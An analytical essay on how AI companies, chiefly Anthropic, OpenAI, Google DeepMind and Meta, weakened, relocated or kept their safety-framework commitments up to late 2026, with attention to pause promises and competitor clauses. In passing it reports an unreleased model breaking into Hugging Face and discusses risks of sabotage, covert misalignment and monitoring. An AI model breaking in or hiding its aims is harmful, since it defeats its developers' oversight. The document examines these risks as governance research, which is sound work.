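# How AI companies revise their safety commitments under competitive pressure

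## What safety frameworks promise and how companies revise them

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy for managing catastrophic risk from its most capable models. Such a model might help a small team make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer networks on its own, or sabotage the company that runs it. The developer lists the dangerous abilities it will test for, sets the level at which each becomes a concern, and commits to protective measures at that level. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. More companies joined after the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting in May 2024. Zhu (2026), in the Oxford Internet Institute study *Silent Revision*, collected every public version and counted twelve developers with a framework by September 2026.

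The companies write and revise these documents themselves. Seven of the twelve have issued at least two versions, and Anthropic has issued nine. A promise from 2023 may therefore now have the same wording, have weaker wording, appear in a different document, or be gone. These changes matter to outsiders too. The frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

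### The if-then commitment

The central promises in a framework are conditional. Zhu credits Holden Karnofsky, who wrote a 2024 report on the subject for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, with describing them as if-then commitments. The developer tests a model for a dangerous ability and compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability that it fixed in advance. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer has promised to respond, usually with a safeguard, meaning a measure that limits misuse, theft or loss of control of the model. Some frameworks have gone further and required the developer to stop training or withhold the model until the safeguard is in place. Companies set these terms in advance so that they commit before they know how much money the model could earn or how close their rivals are.

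In August 2026, for example, OpenAI paused work on its model Astra because the model might have reached the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity. After more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that the model had reached it. The company found that, with suitable tools and access, Astra could discover new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. OpenAI therefore had to apply stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had needed.

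Someone at the company has to judge whether a test result meets the "if" condition. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessment than it would like.

### Names and levels

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. The first version paired levels of capability with sets of required measures called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the standard for the models of the time. ASL-3 is stricter, and Anthropic now applies it to models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make chemical or biological weapons. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed Anthropic to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough from the thresholds,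 or if ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment was complete. Anthropic has also changed what "ASL" means. In 2023 the term referred to both models and safeguards. From 2024 it referred only to safeguards, and since February 2026 Anthropic has used it only for the protections on existing models.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had two capability levels since the revision announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model at High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model at Critical capability could open new routes to harm, and the safeguards must also cover its development. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at Critical.

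Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels. Meta published a Frontier AI Framework in 2025 and replaced it in 2026 with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which grades models by risk, with labels such as "moderate" and "high". Microsoft's document is the Frontier Governance Framework, a title OpenAI also gave to a separate companion document in May 2026. xAI renamed its Risk Management Framework the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework at the end of 2025.

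The table lists the labelled versions in Zhu's corpus, which runs to September 2026.

| Developer | Version | Date | In a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, with AI Safety Levels |
| | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Thresholds separate from safeguards |
| | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New and subdivided thresholds |
| | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower ASL-3 security standard |
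| | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold |
| | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More powers for an oversight trust |
| | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New wording of a weapons threshold |
| | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | New wording of the research threshold |
| OpenAI | Beta | 18 December 2023 | First version |
| | 2 | 15 April 2025 | Two levels, High and Critical |
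| Google DeepMind | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | First version |
| | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | First revision |
| | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | New provision on rivals' models |
| | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Revision with an itemised changelog |
| Meta | 1.1 | 3 February 2025 | First public version |
| | 2 | 7 April 2026 | New title and many additions |
| Microsoft | 1 | 8 February 2025 | First version |
| | 2026 | February 2026 | Less frequent internal review |
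| xAI | Draft | 10 February 2025 | First draft |
| | Draft | 20 February 2025 | Near-identical second draft |
| | 2025 | 20 August 2025 | First version not marked as a draft |
| | 2025 | 30 December 2025 | New title |
| | 2026 | 30 June 2026 | Qualitative risk criteria |
| Naver | 2024 | 17 June 2024 | First version |
| | 2.0 | 7 July 2026 | New assessment criteria |
| Magic | 1.0 | 2 July 2024 | Only version |
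| G42 | 2025 | 6 February 2025 | Only version |
| Amazon | 2025 | 9 February 2025 | Only version |
| Cohere | 1.0 | 11 February 2025 | Only version |
| NVIDIA | 2025 | 17 February 2025 | Only version |

Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 as current. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Two weeks later, when OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, it was still directing readers to the April 2025 framework.

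Version labels are at best a rough guide to how much a framework has changed. Zhu found 86 material changes between Anthropic's versions 2.2 and 3.0, but only five between 3.0 and 3.1. Nine times, a developer replaced a file with altered text but kept the same version name. Most of these replacements corrected typing errors or links. But by late March 2025, Meta had deleted a few words from the scope statement of its version 1.1, so the framework no longer covered models that matched the existing frontier without exceeding it.

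### Who can change the text

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents that companies could change at will. Anthropic and OpenAI each describe theirs as a "living document". California and the European Union have since added publication requirements for revisions, but each developer still approves its own.

Anthropic has the most explicit procedure for revising its framework. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of the board. Anthropic must publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. The policy also requires Anthropic to report regularly on the risks of its models. If a decision to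 go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk (the argument that a model adds little to the danger rivals' models already pose), the trust must explicitly approve the report. Changes to the policy don't need the trust's approval, even if they would remove this requirement.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal safety leaders, reviews safeguards and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. The April 2025 announcement does not name anyone who must approve changes to the framework itself.

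### Weaker, stronger, gone, moved or new

Because companies also reword sentences without changing their obligations, comparing two versions requires a rule for what counts as a change. Zhu treats each commitment separately, whatever its strength from "must" to "may". A change to a commitment is material if it alters the scope, the threshold, the person or body responsible, the strength of the obligation, what the company will disclose, or the consequence of a test result. Zhu ranks "must" and "will" as strongest, followed by "intend" and "aim", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". Dropping an item from a list is material if the list begins with "including", which Zhu reads as defining what the rule covers, but not if it begins with "such as".

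Material changes then fall under five headings.

A revision weakens a commitment when it makes the commitment less binding. For example, Microsoft promised in 2025 to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but in 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months.

A revision strengthens a commitment when it makes the commitment more binding. For example, in April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the company's choice of external reviewers.

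A company can remove a commitment without replacing it. For example, in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to maintaining a list of capabilities that might require more than ASL-2 safeguards, but version 3.0 has no equivalent commitment.

A company can relocate a commitment by moving it from its framework to a companion document or a list of recommendations. Anthropic removed its plans for security audits from the RSP in version 3.0 and now describes them in vaguer terms in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

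Some revisions add an entirely new commitment. Since version 3.0, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has required the company to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals for its safety work.

When a commitment becomes stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu flags it as mixed but counts it as a weakening, which tilts the totals somewhat toward weakening. Added text can also weaken a commitment. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Zhu counts this as a weakening because it loosens what OpenAI must do once a model crosses a threshold. These labels describe how tightly a text binds the company, not whether its models became more dangerous, since a strict rule can be ineffective.

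### What competitive pressure means

Safeguards require money and time. After one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI made a new form of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. Constantin estimated the overhead at roughly 20% of computing power and reported that OpenAI had also paused training for about two weeks. A developer with no competitors could accept such a delay and sell the same model later. If it has competitors, it may lose revenue as customers move to whichever model is ahead, researchers who want to work at the frontier, and influence over how the technology develops and how governments regulate it. Competitive pressure here means the prospect of these losses if rivals release first.

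Anthropic's main argument, set out in the current RSP, is about losing influence. If one developer paused while others went ahead, it says, the least careful firms would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. The argument is coherent, but Anthropic benefits commercially if people accept it, and the company adds that the situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore acted on a forecast about its rivals, which is harder to check than a lost contract. Competitive pressure does not always prevail, since OpenAI's pause on Astra came in the middle of a race.

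### Three explanations for a weaker text

Zhu found that three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure alone does not show why companies made the changes. A company may never have meant a commitment to be binding, may have designed it badly and then corrected it, or may have meant it and later found it too burdensome to keep.

It can be hard to tell why a company loosened a commitment. Anthropic's first RSP required it to evaluate its models every three months. In the first year, the company finished one round three days late, and version 2.0 extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the short interval had led to rushed testing and the extra days had produced better results. This is plausible, and the company disclosed the lapse itself. But a sceptic can answer that Anthropic relaxed a deadline after missing it, and that fewer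 evaluations also mean fewer interruptions, which could help it compete.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same revision. When Anthropic issued version 3.0, which dropped its promise to pause regardless of what rivals did, it said that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid and that no single developer could hold to such standards alone. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. It matters to those people whether Anthropic had been insincere, mistaken or outpaced. The question is which explanation fits each revision and what evidence would let an outsider tell.

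## Promises to pause training or withhold a model

A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or withhold a model until its safeguards are ready. Few promises in a safety framework require a company to give up as much. Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023 and gave it up in two steps, in October 2024 and February 2026. Press accounts tend to date the whole withdrawal to 2026.

### How Anthropic's promise shrank

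In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build more powerful models exceeded its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures. The commitment covered both training and release, and a delay in any required safeguard could trigger it.

Version 2.0 replaced this in October 2024 with a series of responses that Anthropic kept through version 2.2. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve a stopgap that gave the same assurance as the full standard but took less time. The stopgap could involve blocking certain answers, switching to a weaker model for a sensitive subject, or moving the model's weights (the numbers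 learned in training, which a thief would need to copy) to an isolated network. If several stopgaps were adequate for a model already in use, Anthropic would pick the one that changed its customers' experience least.

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to delay a product if its safeguards were not ready. Version 2.0 let Anthropic keep selling the product with stopgap safeguards in place. But if no stopgap was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, if the danger was theft, delete its weights, which is harsher than a pause. The company expected to need such steps rarely.

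Anthropic kept a promise to pause training in one clause, which covered pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. If one of its models needed ASL-3 security and did not yet have it, Anthropic would monitor any new model during pretraining. If the new model became as capable as the first, Anthropic promised, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". It could resume training once it had met that standard, even if the safeguards against misuse were still unfinished. Anthropic also promised to warn its staff that such pauses could happen, and to rehearse them.

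That clause mentioned only ASL-3. Anthropic had ASL-3 protections in place by February 2026, so the clause was unlikely to stop anything. The rest of version 2.2 constrained future models more, because Anthropic promised to work out the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it. A model that could dramatically speed up AI development required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect the weights from state-level attackers. If Anthropic could not meet that standard, it would have had to hold the model back.

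Version 3.0 removed both the pretraining clause and this wider obligation on 24 February 2026. Anthropic described what it was giving up as a commitment to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same. It now recommends its stricter measures to the whole industry, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's own changelog may have contributed to confusion about when the company dropped its plain promise to pause scaling. In the entry for version 2.0, Anthropic describes the update as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic kept that general principle in 2024 but removed the promise to pause, and the changelog does not mention the removal.

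Some readers took version 3.0 to mean that Anthropic would pause only in the cases it listed, all of which depend on what competitors do. In version 3.1, Anthropic therefore clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. By version 3.4, Anthropic had written that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer, even in cases the policy does not cover. On Zhu's scale of obligations, "consider" ranks just above a recommendation. No version had forbidden Anthropic to pause, so the version 3.4 wording only confirms a freedom it already had.

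| Version | Operative words | When they applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Whenever safety procedures fell behind |
| 2.0 to 2.2, from October 2024 | "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" | When ASL-3 safeguards were not ready |
| 2.2, May 2025 | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | When a model in pretraining matched one that lacked the required security |
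| 3.0, February 2026 | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | To the recommendations for the whole industry |
| 3.4, July 2026 | "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" | At Anthropic's discretion |

### What version 3.0 put in its place

The older versions of Anthropic's policy required the company to withhold a model that reached a capability threshold until Anthropic met a named standard. Version 3.0 relies instead on published plans and published arguments about risk. Its central table has four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with new kinds, the opportunity for an AI system to commit sabotage, and the automation of research. For each threshold, the table lists Anthropic's own plans, which the company expects to carry out whatever other companies do, and the more ambitious measures it recommends to every frontier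 developer.

Anthropic's own plans differ most from its recommendations for the industry when it comes to the most powerful models. If AI can dramatically accelerate research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states could not use their models to cause a catastrophe, or steal the weights to do so. This would probably require security near the fourth of the five levels defined by the think tank RAND. At the same threshold, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development work and use AI to check the logs, examine its models for hidden bad tendencies, improve its own attacks on its safeguards, and report on all of this. Anthropic could complete all of these substantial tasks and still fall short of its recommendation. For known weapons and for sabotage, it expects to meet the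 standard it recommends for the industry continuously, but does not guarantee this.

Risk Reports have largely replaced the fixed standards in Anthropic's policy. The company must publish one every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal model that poses significantly more risk than those. Each report describes the dangers the company considered, the evidence, the safeguards and the risk that remains, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. Except in the cases tied to competitors, the policy sets no level of risk at which they must stop.

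Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its argument about misalignment (the danger that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend) in eight claims. Among them are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some of these judgements were wrong. One section covers the argument's limitations, and in another Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the argument. Outside experts can challenge this kind of argument point by point, which was harder when Anthropic simply reported that a standard had been met. But readers have no fixed standard to judge the argument against.

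The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals with target dates. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and promises to grade its own progress publicly. It also says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. One early goal was to develop an in-house method for finding jailbreaks (ways to get a model past its safeguards) that would do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in Anthropic's reward programme. The company had only "moderate confidence" that it would meet this goal by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it did so on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the jailbreaks that outsiders had found between April and September. A non-binding goal can therefore lead to real work, but Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself, and no model's release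 depended on the outcome.

Version 3.0 required outside review only when a Risk Report covered a model capable of dramatically accelerating research and the public version left out information that a safety researcher would need. Since version 3.2 the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, and under the current text Anthropic must then arrange one, either public or private. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish anything except confidential details. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the August report with extensive access to private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but concluded that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

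That disagreement was over a narrow margin. The threshold was a twofold acceleration in AI progress, and Anthropic had reported that the acceleration was below it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. The new system was useful here because the public learned how close the call was, though METR could only publish its doubts and had no power to delay a model.

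### Anthropic's reasons and the answers to them

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite, and some are better than others.

One reason was that capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed one, as with Claude Opus 4.6 two weeks before version 3.0 appeared, which made it hard to apply a rule that stopped work at a threshold. But version 2.2 already said that if Anthropic could not show a model was safely below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and apply the stricter safeguards. Dropping the rule removed this precaution just as the doubtful cases it was meant for became common.

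Anthropic's best reply is that this procedure works only while the stricter safeguards are achievable. The ASL-3 safeguards were, but protection against state attackers may not be, and a company that must have it because of an unclear test could be stopped for a very long time. This is a serious worry, but it concerns the consequences of stopping, so it depends on the argument about competitors below.

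Anthropic also found its fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" because it could not say years in advance which tests or protections a future model would need. It preferred to specify what a developer should be able to argue about its models' safety. This is a good reason to change the lists but a weak reason to drop the consequence attached to them. In version 2.0, Anthropic had already rewritten the ASL-3 requirements to describe results instead of particular measures, while still requiring itself to meet them. Anthropic concedes in version 3.0 that relying on arguments is difficult because developers' ideas of a good risk assessment may differ greatly.

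Slow regulation was another reason. Anthropic had intended its policy as a prototype that other companies might adopt and lawmakers might learn from, and in version 2.2 it called for the whole industry to take up its safeguards. But no rules bound every company to comparable standards, and by Anthropic's account, this left it alone in a promise it had meant others to make too. One objection is that a voluntary promise matters most where there is no law. Legislators have also drawn on these frameworks, so a company that removes a demanding clause removes an example that a future law could have copied.

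Anthropic's other reasons all depend on its argument that if it paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anyone who accepts this argument should want Anthropic to continue in some circumstances where its old policy would have required it to stop. There is also some honesty in withdrawing a promise in advance instead of breaking it later.

The critics' main answer is that Anthropic is one of the companies setting the pace. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the prospectus for the company's stock-market flotation as telling investors that its core business plan was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, and that it would lose to its rivals without this. Max Tegmark, chair of the campaign group Future of Life Institute, calls Anthropic the company most guilty of taking risks with this technology, according to the Swedish news item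 *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that a leading company can pull others towards better practices, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Anthropic could have kept its promise and added an exception in case a reckless rival actually pulled ahead. By its own account, that had not happened by February 2026. Instead, it made the general rule conditional on its rivals, so the promise lapsed in ordinary cases as well as in an emergency. This seems to me the weakest point in Anthropic's defence, regardless of the dispute over whether the company was ever sincere.

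### Meta's rule for high-risk models

Meta made a comparable change to its instruction for models rated "high" risk. The instruction was "Do not release" in its 2025 framework and is "Deploy with mitigations" in the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which replaced that framework in April 2026.

Under the old rule, Meta could release a model rated "high" risk once it had reduced the risk to "moderate", so both the old and new rules allow a model that starts out dangerous to be released with protections. They differ in doubtful cases. The old rule kept the model inside the company until Meta could justify a lower rating. The new rule allows Meta to release a model while it is still rated "high", and the decision rests on evidence that the mitigations work. How much Meta has given up depends on how good that evidence must be. Tests of the unprotected model cannot provide it, because they measure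 the model's danger, not whether a determined user could get past the protections.

This change concerns only release, unlike Anthropic's rewrite. It matters more for a company that publishes its models' weights, because anyone who downloads them can try to remove the protections, and the company cannot take the model back.

### Models withheld and delayed in 2026

Anthropic held models back several times in the year it dropped its promise. It kept its Mythos-class models from general access until June 2026 because they were skilled at finding and exploiting security holes. Version 3.0 of its policy did not require this, since none of its four thresholds concerns hacking. Anthropic had just deleted the passage that came closest to requiring it. In that passage, from version 2.2, it listed cyberattacks as an ability to watch and said it would consider restricted access or a phased release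 for models that were good at them.

In November Anthropic reached one of its own thresholds. Techkoll relayed a Financial Times report, published on the eve of Anthropic's stock-market debut, that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. This was almost certainly the part on automated research. Zinner traced the change through successive versions of the prospectus. On 2 November Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said that it had. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

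Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic also did not identify the future models or state how much acceleration it expected from them, which makes the decision hard to check. Its policy now calls for the security projects, logging, alignment assessments and reports described above, but crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige the company to stop training.

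Nevertheless, on 30 November Anthropic announced a delay, though accounts conflict on what it delayed. Eadicicco reported for CNN that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models (*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Ortutay wrote for the Associated Press that it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks (*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Rojas reported that pretraining would start in January instead of November and that the models already on sale would stay available (*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). Nolan described both a release pause and a training delay, but the detail in her article also concerns training (*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). The best-supported reading is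 that Anthropic postponed the start of a training run, which will presumably postpone the release too.

Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said he was ready to wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, mainly from the teams that build its models.

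The delay is evidence against the cynical view that a company without a binding rule will never slow down. In October Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow its development on its own, but a month later it did, at least briefly. The delay also slightly weakens Anthropic's case for version 3.0. If the company could wait six weeks without an agreement among its rivals, it might have been able to keep a promise limited to pauses of that length. Investors did not seem alarmed. Nolan reports that the shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, although one morning's price for a newly listed company is weak evidence.

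The delay is much weaker evidence that the old rule was unnecessary. Anthropic chose when to stop, for how long, and what progress would be enough to start again. Version 2.2 would have tied the decision to a security standard, which for a model that dramatically sped up AI development meant protection against state-level attackers. Whether the old rule would have applied in November is uncertain, because Anthropic's decision rested partly on models that did not yet exist and the definition of the threshold had changed. If it had applied, a pause would have lasted until Anthropic met the standard, whereas the new delay can end in January even if the standard is still unmet.

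A rule about pausing also matters when nobody pauses, because outsiders can use it to judge a company's decision to continue. Under Anthropic's old text, an outsider could have asked whether the company had the required security and, if it did not, accused it of breaking its promise. Now a decision to continue breaks no promise unless one of the clauses about competitors applies. The public sees the pauses a company chooses to announce but cannot count those a rule would have required. By contrast, when OpenAI paused work on Astra in August, outsiders knew from its framework that a Critical rating would require safeguards during development.

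Amodei still opposes a general halt, writing that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". But he wants a law that would restore much of what his company gave up. Ortutay quotes his call for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match, which is close to Anthropic's 2023 promise but would bind every developer. He also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself, according to Nolan. As in the table in version 3.0, the standard is demanding for the industry and lighter for Anthropic while it acts alone.

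In a roadmap dated 19 October, Anthropic suggested that policies against deploying dangerous models might also need to address how fast research proceeds. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027. The postponed training run is due to begin that same month, so Anthropic may have to decide whether to start it before outsiders can read the new policy. Roadmap goals are not hard commitments, so Anthropic could miss the date without breaking a promise.

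## Clauses that depend on what competitors do

Competitor clauses change a developer's obligations according to what other developers do. When Anthropic stopped promising to pause regardless of what its rivals did, it kept a few promises that apply only if those rivals behave in certain ways. Competitor clauses can allow weaker safeguards or require stronger ones. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival builds a dangerous model without comparable ones. Anthropic must in some cases strengthen its safeguards to match those of its rivals.

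Clauses that let a company lower its safety standards in response to competitors rely on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. If a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from one company's unprotected model, a second model with the same ability may add little danger. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) think it generally sensible to measure a model against some baseline, such as a world without AI. They object to using competitors' current models because that baseline moves whenever a competitor lowers its standards.

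### The first competitor clauses

Critics singled out OpenAI's competitor clause when the company added it in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025), but Anthropic had included a narrow one in its first policy in September 2023. According to Williams and colleagues, this clause let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. Anthropic would do so only in consultation with governments.

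In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced this with a much broader clause, which Anthropic kept through version 2.2. It applied if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. It no longer required an emergency or a bad actor. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Anthropic no longer had to consult governments first, but it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to press the US government to regulate.

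All of this was in a footnote to the sentence about how Anthropic changes its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity argues that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This fairly describes the October 2024 text, but the first version covered only an emergency. The employee also concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast".

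Google DeepMind and OpenAI added such clauses later. OpenAI's 2023 framework and Google DeepMind's first, in May 2024, had none. Google DeepMind's second framework, in February 2025, said the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The idea dates from 2023, and its general form from October 2024, six months before the criticism of OpenAI.

### Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework

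OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* deals with rivals in section 4.3. The clause applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability in a category that OpenAI tracks, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust the level of safeguards it requires in that category, on four conditions:

- OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
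- It judges that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI mentioned only a rival's release in its announcement, but under the framework itself, a rival only has to develop the system to trigger the clause. This is hard to reconcile with the marginal-risk argument, since criminals cannot switch to a model they cannot access.

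The fourth condition is less strict than it sounds, because if the rival's safeguards stopped 60% of misuse attempts, OpenAI could comply by stopping 61%. The second condition offers more protection because it concerns actual harm. However, OpenAI applies it without any outsider's agreement, and the framework does not define a meaningful increase. Section 4.3 does not name a decision-maker either, so the decision would presumably fall to OpenAI's leadership, as usual. The section also does not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves its own. If the rival had published its model's weights, the reason for the adjustment might be permanent.

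It is also unclear what OpenAI would be adjusting. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, calls the 2025 framework clearly better than its predecessor but objects that its sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance. Outsiders will struggle to notice that a company has lowered a standard whose level it never specified.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without formally adjusting its requirements. Under section 4.2 of its Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. If rivals had raised that baseline, the group could find weaker safeguards sufficient, and OpenAI could release the model. The duties in section 4.3 to announce an adjustment and keep safeguards more protective than the rival's would then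 arguably not apply. OpenAI would still have to publish its reasoning for a major deployment, though it may summarise or redact it. This seems a larger gap than section 4.3, which at least requires a public announcement.

OpenAI may drop Section 4.3 in its rewrite of the framework. TechSpot reported that the company planned to involve outside organisations as its safeguards develop. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the companion document it wrote to meet legal requirements, has no competitor clause. One of its tests for biological and chemical weapons compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's new release would not change the result. But OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

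### Google DeepMind and the companies with vaguer wording

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) dropped the earlier sentence about adopting protocols. Instead, it made rivals' models one of the factors Google considers when deciding whether a model that could enable serious misuse is safe enough to release. If another company's public model has reached the same critical capability level with less effective safeguards, Google reasons that its own release is less likely to add much risk. An "appropriate governance function", which the framework does not identify, decides whether the whole safety argument is adequate.

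Under a separate provision on theft, Google may accept less security than it recommends if a model's abilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. It may also only match the security that other companies apply to similar models, whereas OpenAI must remain more protective than the rival it cites. Google does not have to announce that it has used either provision. It aims to inform governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but it probably would not classify a model that way after accepting its risk on the grounds that it adds little to the risk from existing models.

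For models that can accelerate AI research, version 3.0 leaves rivals out of the list of considerations for deployment safeguards, although it keeps the comparison of security levels. The omission makes sense because the risk that Google could lose control of one of its own systems is no more acceptable when a competitor runs the same risk.

Williams and colleagues found explicit or implicit comparisons with competitors in at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks published by October 2025. The six were those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta made the comparison in the threshold itself. Under its 2025 framework, since replaced, a model reached the "critical" level only if a given catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If this rule is read literally, two equally dangerous models could each keep the other below the threshold,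 because neither would be necessary for the catastrophe.

Microsoft considers how much a model adds beyond existing tools, including models with public weights. Amazon considers whether a model gives more help than existing research or tools. Its example is internet search, so it may not have had rival models in mind. xAI was not among the six, though it has revised its framework twice since then.

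### Anthropic's Appendix A

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy has no equivalent of the old footnote. Its Appendix A instead sets out three scenarios in which competitors' behaviour makes Anthropic do more.

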